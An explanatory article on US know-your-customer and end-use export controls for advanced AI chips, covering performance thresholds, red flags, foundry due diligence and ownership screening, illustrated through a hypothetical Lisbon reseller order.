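# Know-your-customer and end-use controls for dual-use computing

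## What the controls cover and what they try to find out

Governments and suppliers use know-your-customer and end-use controls on computing to try to establish who will receive powerful chips, or rent time on them, and for what purpose. Under know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, which are familiar from banking, a supplier identifies a customer, verifies the identity, judges the risk and monitors the customer afterwards. End-use controls concern what the customer then does. They require a government licence for a sale that would not otherwise need one if the buyer means to use the goods for something like missile design.

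American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and the United States has written most of the rules that matter for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. In October 2022 BIS placed special controls on the processors used in AI data centres, mainly targeting China. It revised the controls a year later and explained its reasons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The agency feared that the chips would help China develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and surveillance technology, through both supercomputers and AI models that improve the design of these weapons and technologies.

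### One chip, many uses

The H100, a data-centre processor from the American company Nvidia, is an example of a dual-use chip. Nvidia markets it for training and running large language models, aligning DNA sequences and predicting protein structures. In a technical post from the chip's launch, Nvidia (2022) also listed disease diagnosis, climate modelling and routing robots through a warehouse. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), BIS guidance from May 2025 named nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and electronic warfare among the possible uses of advanced chips.

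Both lists are right because the chip is general-purpose. It multiplies grids of numbers and adds up the results very fast, and the arithmetic is the same whether the numbers describe a tumour or a warhead, so a hospital and a weapons laboratory could order the same server.

Regulators once hoped to separate buyers by the machines they bought. In 2006 BIS dropped its old performance measure because it gave similar scores to two very different sorts of computer, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). One sort used cheap, widely available microprocessors. The other sort, which mattered more for national security, was made to special order and included vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. A better formula might have separated the sensitive buyers because they wanted different hardware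 from everyone else, but today they want the same hardware.

### What a technical limit measures

A performance limit still has a job to do, which is to pick out the chips powerful enough to be worth checking. The EAR's measure is total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The 2 is there because datasheets conventionally count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS normally equals the advertised speed in teraFLOPS or TOPS (trillions of operations per second). Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds their scores. If it can work at several bit lengths, the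 highest score counts.

Working this out for an H100 involves one trap. Nvidia advertises 1,979 teraFLOPS at 16 bits for the H100 SXM, the faster version of the chip, which would give a TPP of almost 32,000. But a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet explains that this speed assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that exploits zeros in the data, and that the speed without it is half as high. BIS counts only "dense" performance, without the shortcut. Half of 1,979 is about 989, and the technical notes of Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, give the dense figure as 989.4. So:

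**TPP of one H100 = 989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,830**

The calculation gives the same result at 8 bits, since the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Under the 2023 rule, a chip falls into the most tightly controlled category at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. A smaller chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 can also qualify if it does enough computing for its area. BIS divides TPP by the silicon's area in square millimetres and sets the threshold at 5.92. The H100, at 814 square millimetres, scores about 19.

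At 64-bit precision, which Nvidia promotes for scientific computing, the H100 reaches only 67 teraFLOPS, giving it a TPP of 4,288, below the 4,800 threshold. The chip far exceeds the threshold only in the lower-precision arithmetic used for AI, so the measure fits worries about AI better than it fits older worries about weapons simulation on supercomputers.

Every H100 of this version has the same TPP, wherever it ends up. If BIS moved the threshold, it would tighten or loosen controls on hospitals and weapons laboratories alike. The 2023 entry takes some account of purpose, since it excludes chips below 4,800 TPP if their maker neither designs nor markets them for data centres. But that exclusion depends on the product's intended market, so an exporter learns nothing from it about a particular buyer.

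### Item, destination and user

Export rules make up for this by combining three kinds of control.

Item controls apply to the goods themselves. Advanced computing chips have their own entry on the EAR's control list, and so do computers that contain them. Morgan Lewis describes these controls as "strict liability", meaning that an exporter who ships a listed chip without a required licence has broken the rule, whatever they knew or believed.

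Destination controls depend on where an item is being sent. For advanced chips, they cover countries under US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the EAR, which includes China) and other countries that BIS lists over national-security or missile concerns, with exceptions for some close partners. In November 2026, BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the addition by citing an unusually high risk of diversion, which means that an item goes to a user, use or place other than the one declared or permitted.

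End-user and end-use controls depend on who the customer is and what the customer plans to do with the item. The Entity List, for example, lists organisations that can receive controlled exports only under a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Other provisions require a licence for any item under the EAR, even an ordinary one, if it will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in certain countries. Many of these provisions apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which under the EAR includes awareness that the use is highly probable.

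Suppose a server maker has one rack of H100s and four possible buyers:

- A hospital in Germany can have it without a licence.
- A hospital in Shanghai needs a licence because of the destination, although its purpose is just as innocent.
- The Frankfurt office of a Shanghai company needs one too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the requirement follows the headquarters of the customer or of its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, wherever the customer itself is located.
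- A German engineering firm plans to run simulations for a Chinese military-intelligence agency. If the server maker knows of the plan, the sale needs a licence. If the firm keeps quiet, its order looks exactly like the German hospital's.

A chip that leaves the United States stays under the EAR, so reselling it from one foreign country to another can require a separate BIS licence. The EAR also cover certain items that foreign firms make entirely abroad with US technology, under the foreign direct product rules. The one for advanced chips applies to destinations worldwide, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

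### Who can see what

Many companies stand between the designer of a chip and the person who runs a program on it, and what they know about the customer varies widely. Nvidia designs the H100 chip, for example, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates it. Other firms build servers around it, and distributors sell the servers, often to other distributors. A data-centre operator then installs the servers, and a cloud provider (sometimes the same company) rents them out by the hour or the year.

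| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | The chip's exact performance; orders from server makers and big direct customers | Who ends up with the finished servers |
| Server maker | Number and type of machines; the immediate buyer; the first delivery address | Where a distributor's stock goes next |
| Distributor | The buyer's company papers, order history and stated purpose | Whether the buyer keeps the goods |
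| Freight forwarder | Labels, declared contents, route and recipient | What is in the box, if the label is false |
| Bank | Who pays, and from which country | Whether the goods match the invoice |
| Data-centre operator | The machines, their power draw and the tenant who leases the space | What a tenant does on its own machines |
| Cloud provider | Account details, payments, login addresses, and the amount and timing of use | The content of the computation; the people behind a reseller's account |

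No party in the table has complete information. The chip designer knows the most about the hardware and has the most control over supply, but it is furthest from the end use. The cloud provider is closest to the use, but it first deals with the customer long after the chips have shipped.

The last two rows can be divided further. BIS acknowledged this in its AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 scheme for licensing chips worldwide that it never enforced and has since rescinded. As the law firm Kelley Drye explains in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025), one company may own the building, another may guard it, a third may own the chips, a fourth may run network security, and yet another party may use the computing. An exporter who asks who the customer is can therefore get a truthful answer that names only one of these parties.

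Privacy features in the hardware can also limit what a provider learns about its customers. In a white paper on the H100 chip, Nvidia (2022) describes how a cloud provider can split one H100 into as many as seven isolated parts and rent each to a different client. The chip also supports "confidential computing", which, according to Nvidia, seals off the entire workload inside a protected area of the hardware. A hospital has good reason to want this for patient records, but it may leave the provider with no technical way to see what a customer is computing.

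BIS has responded by requiring more parties to investigate their customers. When it opened a route for licensed chip sales to China in January 2026, the conditions in the Federal Register required the final recipient to run its own "rigorous" KYC checks to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips over a network. The November 2026 rule on remote computing requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters all to investigate their customers. Each party still investigates from its own position in the supply chain, and the findings are useful only if somebody combines them.

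### Stand-ins for intent

Governments want to know what a customer intends to do, but they cannot observe intent, and a customer may change its mind after delivery. Each check therefore tests something that a supplier or an inspector can observe and that tends to go along with intent. Five such proxies are in common use: identity, ownership, declared purpose, location and pattern of use. Checks based on any of these stop some harmless customers and pass some dangerous ones.

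Identity checks work well against an organisation with a record. If a listed weapons institute orders servers under its own name, a search of the Entity List will catch the order. But these checks rely on past conduct to predict future conduct, so they can't do the same for a company founded last month.

Ownership checks are meant to address that weakness. The rule about ultimate parents treats the location of the parent company's headquarters as a sign of where the computing power will be used. This catches a new subsidiary of a company already under suspicion. However, it also catches businesses that are unlikely to pose a risk, such as the German branch of a Chinese supermarket chain, and it misses the engineering firm in the example above, whose owners raise no suspicion.

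A customer's declared purpose is the most direct evidence of how the computing will be used, but it is also the easiest to fake. Morgan Lewis warns data centres against relying on standard contract clauses and signed self-certifications, since recent enforcement cases show that a signature does not outweigh other signs of trouble. BIS still gives purpose some weight. Its November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products for shoppers or posts for social-media users, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat.

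Inspectors can check a chip's location by visiting the site. For a long time, location was also a fair guide to how chips were used, because anyone who wanted the computing power needed the machine. Remote access has weakened that link. A server in Malaysia can run a job for a customer in Shenzhen, and an inspector who visited would still find every chip at its declared location. BIS (2026) gave this as the reason for its November rule, which it designed to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments.

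Pattern of use means how many chips a customer runs, for how long and in what arrangement. It is the only one of the five that reflects what the customer does, but suppliers can observe it only after access has begun. Before then, they can consider the size of the customer's data centre. According to Morgan Lewis, BIS's May 2025 guidance singles out data centres of 10 megawatts or more for extra scrutiny, because a site of that size may hold enough chips to train AI models for a restricted party. Size shows only what a customer could do, and many customers with large data centres are legitimate.

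Morgan Lewis tells its clients that the controls require judgments, "many of which will be, by their very nature, wrong." Checking several proxies together is more promising than relying on one. A front company can easily pass any single check, but it is harder to keep its name, owners, stated purpose, delivery site and bank transfers consistent. In a case US prosecutors brought in August 2025, the alleged smugglers took payment from companies in China and Hong Kong while the shipping papers named different buyers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

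## What a seller must find out before shipping chips

Under American law, a chip seller can usually take a customer's word for who will use the goods and for what, if nothing looks wrong. The main text on this point is BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* of the EAR, known as the "Know Your Customer" guidance, parts of which date from 1996. Under the guidance, an exporter need not "go behind" a customer's statements unless a red flag appears or another rule expressly requires it. A red flag is an abnormal circumstance suggesting that an item may be headed for a forbidden user, use or destination.

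A seller's obligations therefore depend on what counts as a red flag and how hard the seller has to look for one. Suppose a server maker in Texas receives an order for 500 AI servers, each containing eight H100s, from a reseller in Lisbon that was founded eleven weeks ago. At an assumed price of $250,000 per server, the order is worth $125 million. The reseller offers to pay in full in advance, asks for delivery to a freight forwarder's warehouse, and declines the installation included in the price. It describes the end users as "European cloud customers".

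### Classifying the goods and screening the names

The seller first classifies what it is selling, and it is strictly liable for a wrong classification. The H100 is far above the total processing performance (TPP) threshold, so servers that contain it are controlled as well. The order's 4,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 63 million (4,000 × 15,830).

The seller then checks the destination. Shipping advanced chips to Portugal does not in itself require a licence, so for the reseller in Lisbon the requirement depends on who the customer is and what the seller knows. If the same reseller were in Kuala Lumpur, the seller would have needed a licence since November 2026, whatever it believed about the customer. BIS makes an exception for buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, provided the seller files reports.

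Next, the seller checks the names of the reseller, its directors, the freight forwarder and any end user the reseller has named against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the US government's lists of restricted parties. An eleven-week-old company is unlikely to be on it. BIS has added red flags for listed organisations that reappear under new names. One is a new customer whose senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of an organisation on the Entity List. Another is a new customer who wants something the supplier originally designed for a company that is now listed. To notice either, the seller has to check people and past orders as well as company names.

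Sellers can check trade data as well as the lists. In guidance for banks, BIS recommends checking customers against data on companies that have shipped high-priority goods to Russia since 2023, but a company with no trading history will pass that check too. The seller must also find out where the reseller's ultimate parent has its headquarters, since a Chinese parent would trigger a licence requirement even if the reseller is in Lisbon.

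### Asking about use and looking for red flags

The reseller will not use the servers itself, which is a red flag in its own right. BIS tells exporters to be suspicious when the ultimate owner or user of an item is uncertain, particularly when sellers of such items would typically know who it is, and it names advanced computing items as an example. A seller can generally rely on the information it has received, but a seller of advanced chips that has received none about the end user already has a red flag to resolve. The description "European cloud customers" does not resolve it.

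BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published in May 2025, lists warning signs specific to AI chips. According to the law firm Crowell, these include an order with no final delivery or installation address, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has the infrastructure for the chips. Another law firm, Reed Smith, lists sudden jumps in orders and residential addresses. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, BIS also recommends that sellers check when the customer was incorporated, who owns it and what its data centre can handle.

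A seller can check a buyer's claims about infrastructure against the power the servers need. A server with eight H100s can draw around 10 kilowatts, so 500 such servers need about 5 megawatts before cooling. No ordinary warehouse has that much power, and a data centre that does should be able to show a contract for the electricity. But spare power proves only that the site could run the servers. A dishonest reseller could show the same data-centre lease to three server makers, none of whom would know about the other two orders.

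Since November 2026, the seller has had to check the people who will rent the machines as well as the building that will house them. BIS's remote-computing rule requires "robust" due diligence that covers any direct or indirect ownership or control from China, Macau or another embargoed country. This express requirement overrides the general permission to take a customer's word. The rule applies to data centres that supply more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in those places, or with a parent there, and the Lisbon order is more than five times that size.

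The seller can now put its questions to the reseller. The guidance lists the red flags but leaves it to the seller to judge the answers, which might look like this:

| Red flag in the order | An answer that could resolve it | An answer that should not |
|---|---|---|
| The company is eleven weeks old | The founders ran a known hosting business, and former suppliers confirm it | A new website and a certificate of incorporation |
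| The delivery address is a freight forwarder's warehouse | A named data centre, with a date for moving the servers there | "We will decide after customs clearance" |
| The reseller has not named the end users | Signed contracts with tenants, whom the seller can contact | A form on which the reseller promises not to re-export |
| It offers full payment in advance | A named investor, whose bank confirms the source of the money | A transfer from an unrelated company in Hong Kong |
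| It refuses installation | The data centre's own engineers will do the work and will send the serial numbers | No reason, or a different reason each time |

All five of these have innocent explanations. Some new cloud companies, for example, have rich investors and pay early to secure scarce chips. The seller should look for answers like those in the middle column, which somebody other than the reseller can confirm.

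### Resolving the doubts or stopping the sale

Suppose the reseller replies with a letter from a data centre near Porto. The seller finds the operator's telephone number independently and calls. The operator confirms a lease with 6 megawatts of power, a German drug company confirms that it will rent the servers, and both agree to let the seller's engineers install them. If the ownership checks also find no problems, the seller has explanations for what raised its doubts and can ship.

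The operator may instead say it has never heard of the reseller, which then apologises and names a different site the next morning. Under the guidance, the seller must then either refuse the sale or send BIS all the relevant information, usually in a licence application, and wait for an answer. An applicant has to obtain documentary evidence about the transaction and must not conceal material facts, so the seller can't submit the Porto letter and leave out the telephone call.

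Many real cases must fall between these two. For example, the operator might confirm the lease while the reseller declines to name its tenants, citing confidentiality. The guidance's test is whether the red flags "can be explained or justified". It does not specify how much proof is enough, so two careful compliance officers could disagree.

The seller keeps its records for five years, whether or not it makes the sale. The file on Lisbon should contain the original order, the screening results, the questions and answers, and the name of the person who approved or refused the sale. This file protects a seller that asked good questions, but it is also the first thing an investigator will want to see if the seller wrote down its doubts and shipped anyway.

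A seller that followed every step would have a strong argument that it acted in good faith, but BIS has not promised in the guidance to accept that argument. In October 2004, BIS (2004) proposed a "safe harbor" for exporters that would have incorporated the red flags. The agency also planned to delete a statement that the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR", but that statement is still there.

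### What counts as knowledge

If the server maker ships with its doubts unresolved, BIS may later find that it had "knowledge" of a violation. The legal definition, as quoted by the law firm MassPoint, covers positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur, and also "awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence." BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them.

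So the government can point to the warehouse, the advance payment and the data centre operator that had never heard of the buyer, and argue that anyone who saw all this was aware of a high probability of diversion. It does not need an email from the seller admitting that the servers are going to Shenzhen. The definition puts no percentage on "high probability". Presumably one in ten is too low and nine in ten is enough, but a seller whose suspicion falls in between has to guess.

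BIS calls deliberate ignorance "self-blinding" and gives the example of a company that instructs its sales force to tell potential customers not to discuss the end use, end user or final destination. Such a policy does not shield the company from liability, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case.

BIS can attribute what one employee knows to the whole company. If a salesman in Europe hears that servers ordered for Lisbon are really for a customer in Shenzhen, BIS may treat the server maker as knowing this, even if its compliance officer in Texas never finds out. The agency therefore expects companies to have procedures for passing such information to senior staff, and warns that failing to set them up could itself be a form of self-blinding.

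BIS can also settle what a seller knew by telling it, in an "is informed" letter, that certain shipments carry too great a risk and need a licence. The requirement applies whatever the company's own checks suggest. BIS sent Nvidia such a letter in August 2022, six weeks before the first chip controls, covering exports of the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, to China and Russia. If BIS had intelligence about the Lisbon reseller, it could write to the Texas server maker in the same way, without publishing what it knew.

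A letter is fast, but it binds only the company that receives it, and the reseller could take its order to a competitor. Public guidance can reach every company at once. In May 2025 BIS warned that China's own advanced chips, such as certain Huawei Ascend processors, were likely made in violation of the EAR. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* observed that this guidance "confers BIS's own knowledge onto industry". A company that deals in those chips after the warning will struggle to claim that it didn't know.

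### Chip factories and the Sophgo case

The Texas server maker at least knows how powerful its servers are. A foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs, may not know how powerful the finished chips will be. It prints the circuits on a silicon wafer, which it or another company cuts into pieces called dies. Often a different company packages the dies, sometimes putting several together with fast memory. Foundries have traditionally relied on the designer to tell them what the finished chip can do.

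This arrangement failed at TSMC, the largest foundry. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and later barred foreign foundries from using American technology to make chips for it without a licence. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a TSMC die inside. The chips TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, turned out to be Huawei's Ascend 910B, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

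In a letter in August 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' committee on China, called Sophgo a front company and wrote that Huawei had used it to obtain "millions" of Ascend dies from TSMC.

Screening Sophgo's name would not have helped, since the company was not yet on the list. Under a technical red flag that BIS issued in 2023, foundries had to investigate a chip for a Chinese customer only if it would have more than 50 billion transistors and contain high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors use. In explaining its new foundry rule, BIS (2025) conceded that a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance threshold. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and hire a packaging company to build it into something more powerful. Some contracts also prohibited foundries from analysing the customer's design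 file, and even a foundry that analysed the file could find it difficult to work out the chip's performance.

The foundry due diligence rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, reverses the burden. The Texas server maker can ship to Lisbon unless it knows, or has reason to suspect, that something is wrong. A foundry has to start from the opposite assumption. If it makes a logic chip (one that computes, as opposed to storing data) with a "16/14 nanometre" or more advanced process, BIS presumes that the chip is an AI processor for data centres. That covers a great many harmless chips, including the processors in modern phones. The foundry must treat each one as controlled unless it can rebut the presumption, and the rule allows this in three situations:

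- BIS trusts the designer. It began with a list of 33 "approved" designers, including Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm. It also created a category of "authorised" designers, which are companies headquartered in Taiwan or in certain partner countries, with no Chinese parent, that agree to let the foundry report on them to BIS every quarter.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
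- One of 24 approved packaging companies does the work and gives the same attestation.

The limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029 for packages without high-bandwidth memory. BIS chose transistors because a foundry can estimate their number without the customer's help:

**Approximated transistor count = transistor density × area of the die**

The density is the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. With a process that fits 100 million, a die reaches 30 billion transistors at 300 square millimetres. A die the size of the H100's, at 814 square millimetres, would have about 81 billion. Real designs leave some space unused, so the formula tends to overstate the count. The test is therefore unlikely to miss a chip that exceeds the threshold, but it sometimes inconveniences designers of large, harmless chips.

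The formula measures complexity, which is only a rough guide to AI performance, but the customer cannot change the result by filling in a form differently. Approved and authorised designers, however, still supply a datasheet or other statement that their chips are below the performance limits, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*. BIS kept self-declaration but restricted who may use it. For authorised designers, the foundry must complete a vetting form covering whether the company is legitimate, whether it matches a name on the screening list and whether anyone in the deal seems to be overpaying. Any "yes" that points to a problem is a red flag until the foundry resolves it.

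For over a year, it was unclear whether the rule would be enforced. Tom's Hardware reported that the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. In his letter, Moolenaar called the position ambiguous and asked whether foundries could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the new checks. BIS has acted as though the rule is in force. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approved status from April to December 31, 2026. After that date, a designer will count as authorised only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days.

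The November 2026 rule then made the presumption harder to rebut. A foundry or packaging company can no longer rely on its own transistor count if the designer is in a country where advanced chips need a licence, or has its ultimate parent there. These countries include China and the five that BIS added in the same rule, among them Singapore. The rule is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up disguised companies in South-East Asia, splitting AI processors into dies below the transistor limit and having them made in South Korea or Taiwan, according to a report for a South Korean technology newspaper (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*).

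For example, a locally owned start-up in Singapore might design a network chip with 12 billion transistors. Until November, TSMC could have packaged the chip, attested to the count and shipped it to Singapore without a licence. Now either BIS must approve the start-up as a designer or the foundry must apply for a licence. A transistor count taken from one package is as reliable as before, but it cannot show whether the customer plans to combine several chips later, and BIS has decided to vet the designer as well for these countries. The burden will fall mostly on small firms, which, as 이 notes, were the main users of the attestations.

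### The incentive to ask less

Sellers outside the foundry business still work under the ordinary standard, which gives them a reason not to look closely at buyers. A seller earns money from the sale, and the less it learns about the buyer, the harder it is to prove that it knew of a problem.

The Lisbon order gives a rough sense of the incentive. At a 10% profit margin, the server maker would earn $12.5 million. The law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, here $250 million. A seller that cared only about money, and expected to pay the maximum if caught, would lose on average only if the chance of a penalty were above 5% (12.5 ÷ 250). At half the maximum, the chance would have to be above 10%. If asking fewer questions reduced the chance of the maximum penalty from 8% to 3%, the sale would go from an expected loss to an expected profit. This calculation leaves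 out criminal prosecution and the loss of export rights, which add to the deterrent.

The rule on wilful avoidance is meant to remove that advantage, and it works best when the avoidance leaves evidence, such as an instruction to the sales team. It is weaker against a company that has never asked its customers much. BIS warns sellers against cutting off information that reaches them "in the normal course of business", but very little information reaches such a company that way. For advanced chips, BIS has partly closed this gap by treating uncertainty about the end user as a red flag and by expressly requiring due diligence in the November rule.

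A seller must ask questions, verify information and refrain from suspicious transactions once a red flag has appeared or where a specific rule demands it. The guidance does not go that far for an ordinary sale without warning signs, so any case against a seller has to begin with what the seller saw at the time. Political arguments can easily miss this limit of the general standard. After a Senate hearing in December 2026, Geraghty (2026) wrote in *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips* that companies have to do all these things, and rejected the defence that Nvidia could not have known about customers who resold its chips.

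Foreign companies have less protection. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard, BIS warned in May 2025 that it may add foreign parties to the Entity List even if they have not violated the EAR. The grounds would be acting against US security interests, for example by training AI models that could support Chinese military intelligence. A data centre in Porto could therefore lose its supply of American chips without BIS having to prove what its operator knew.

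Sellers complain that the government expects more of them while explaining less. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), published in November 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes BIS as emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry, and calls for steps to keep the burden of compliance manageable. The list of red flags has grown to 29. BIS added eight in December 2024 alone, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. BIS added the newest, on customers with owners on the Entity List, in September 2025 and suspended it that November. It is due to return on January 10, 2027, under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). A company that trained its staff on it in 2025 may have to do so again.

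The official estimates of the burden are small. BIS expected the foundry rule to produce 375 extra licence applications a year, each taking 29.4 minutes, or about 184 hours in total. In April 2026 it estimated that 20 more designers would need 385 hours to become approved, about 19 hours each. The half-hour figure is hard to believe for anything like the Lisbon order, where the seller would have to trace owners, call a data centre and check a lease before filling in the form. A distributor with 30 employees can't pay a department to do this, as Nvidia can, but if it wants to sell $125 million of AI servers, it can reasonably expect to spend more than a few hours checking the customer.

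More precise guidance would help honest sellers most, but it would also help smugglers. When BIS told foundries to look out for chips with more than 50 billion transistors, it also revealed the threshold to evaders, who could stay below it. A published list of acceptable documents for new resellers would have the same weakness, because a dishonest reseller could read it before placing an order.

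## Identifying the customer and its owners

When the Texas server maker questioned the Lisbon reseller, it assumed that it knew the reseller's identity and owners. Software can do much of the name checking. Tracing owners is harder because it depends on records that many countries do not collect, verify or show to a foreign seller.

### Matching names and addresses

To screen a customer, an exporter runs its name through a program that compares it with every entry on the Consolidated Screening List. Looking only for exact matches would miss the smallest misspelling, so many programs use fuzzy matching, which scores how alike two names are and reports every pair above a score the exporter has chosen. One common method counts edits, meaning the letters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other:

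**Similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ letters in the longer name)**

Matching names by edit distance works well for typing errors but badly for transliteration. In 2019 BIS put the Chinese supercomputer maker Sugon on the Entity List. The company uses "Sugon" in English, but a clerk might write its Chinese name, 曙光 ("dawn"), as "Shuguang" by sound or "Dawning" by translation. Suppose a list contained only "Shuguang". "Sugon" would be four edits away, a similarity of 50%, while "Shougang", the name of an unrelated steelmaker, would be two edits away, at 75%. A program that flagged similarities of 70% or more would catch Shougang and miss Sugon. Lowering the threshold to 50% would catch both, along with many innocent customers that somebody would have to clear by hand.

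To address this, lists include known aliases, but these help only with names officials have already come across. Directors' names are even harder to check. Many thousands of people are called Wang Wei, so a match means little without a date of birth or passport number.

Exporters can also check a customer's address against the Entity List. BIS began listing addresses without company names in 2024, according to the research firm Kharon. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025) that these addresses can belong to logistics companies or corporate secretarial firms with high volumes of diversion. An address match can flag a newly founded company, but it can also flag a legitimate business that uses the same secretarial firm. A smuggler can avoid a match by renting a mailbox elsewhere.

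A new company at a new address matches no listed name or address, and BIS's process for adding names makes it hard to catch up. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes the Treasury must find "specific and articulable facts" against an organisation and vote by majority to list it, and BIS then publishes a rule. A replacement company can take a few hours to set up and cost a few hundred dollars. In the Federal Register, BIS described publishing rule after rule to add affiliates of organisations it had already listed, while the risk remained that those organisations would create more.

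A listing does not automatically cover a subsidiary, which is a separate legal person. It does cover a branch in the same country, which is legally the same organisation under another name. *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that under this standard even a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia fell outside the listing. BIS has tried two ways of reaching the companies that a list misses, one based on where the parent company is and the other on the share of the customer that listed organisations own.

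### The headquarters test

The headquarters test applies to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. For example, the Frankfurt office of a Shanghai company needs a licence for a rack of H100s. BIS introduced the test on November 17, 2023.

The AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into a different part of the EAR. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements, exporters had to guess whether the older headquarters requirement had gone too. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, added to the confusion by deciding that the announcement was itself a rule, which could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*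 (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) describes how BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that the headquarters requirement had applied throughout.

The guidance created a problem for anyone who had wrongly guessed what the rules required. It referred companies to the procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*, took as a possible sign that BIS expected them to review past sales. But BIS also told "bona fide" data centre operators, without defining the term, that until further notice the guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had.

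A licence for these customers is hard to get. In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider some chip exports to China case by case, but it kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China (Federal Register, 2026). On paper, a Shanghai company could therefore have a better chance of getting such a chip for its Shanghai data centre than for its Frankfurt office.

### The 50% affiliates rule

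BIS's second test, the affiliates rule, took effect on September 29, 2025. It extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company that is at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by listed organisations. BIS borrowed the threshold from the Treasury, which has long used it for financial sanctions. The rule covers the same goods as the owner's listing, so it applies to much more than chips. It also applies to companies owned by listed military end users and by some people and organisations under Treasury sanctions.

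The exporter starts at the top of the ownership chain and repeats one sum at each layer:

**A company is restricted if listed and restricted owners together hold at least 50% of it.**

If a customer's owners face different restrictions, the strictest set applies to the customer. An exporter is strictly liable if it gets the customer's ownership wrong. If it knows that a listed organisation owns part of a customer but not how much, it must find out, obtain a licence or find an applicable exception.

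The rule was in force for six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025, after trade talks with China. BIS then extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, so the rule is not in force in early December 2026. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities for two months* (2026) reported that China, in turn, was extending the suspension of its own measures for the same length of time, as part of the two countries' trade consultations. The rule's future may depend more on those negotiations than on whether it catches smugglers.

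During the suspension, BIS's list-based restrictions apply only to listed organisations and addresses, according to the law firm Fenwick. An exporter still cannot knowingly sell to a subsidiary that is acting as a front for its listed parent. But the parent's 50% stake is no longer enough by itself to prohibit the sale, and the government has to show what the exporter knew.

### One ownership chain under both tests

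Suppose the buyer is a data-centre company in Lisbon with three layers of ownership:

- At the top, two Chinese companies on the Entity List own 35% and 15% of a holding company in Singapore. A Singaporean family owns the other 50%.
- The Singapore holding company owns 50% of the Lisbon company. Its Portuguese founder owns the rest.
- The Lisbon company wants to buy the servers.

Under the affiliates rule, the two stakes held by listed parties add up to 50% (35 + 15), so the Singapore company is restricted. It then counts as a fully restricted owner at the next layer, so its whole 50% stake in the Lisbon company counts. The Lisbon company is therefore restricted too, and the server maker needs a licence.

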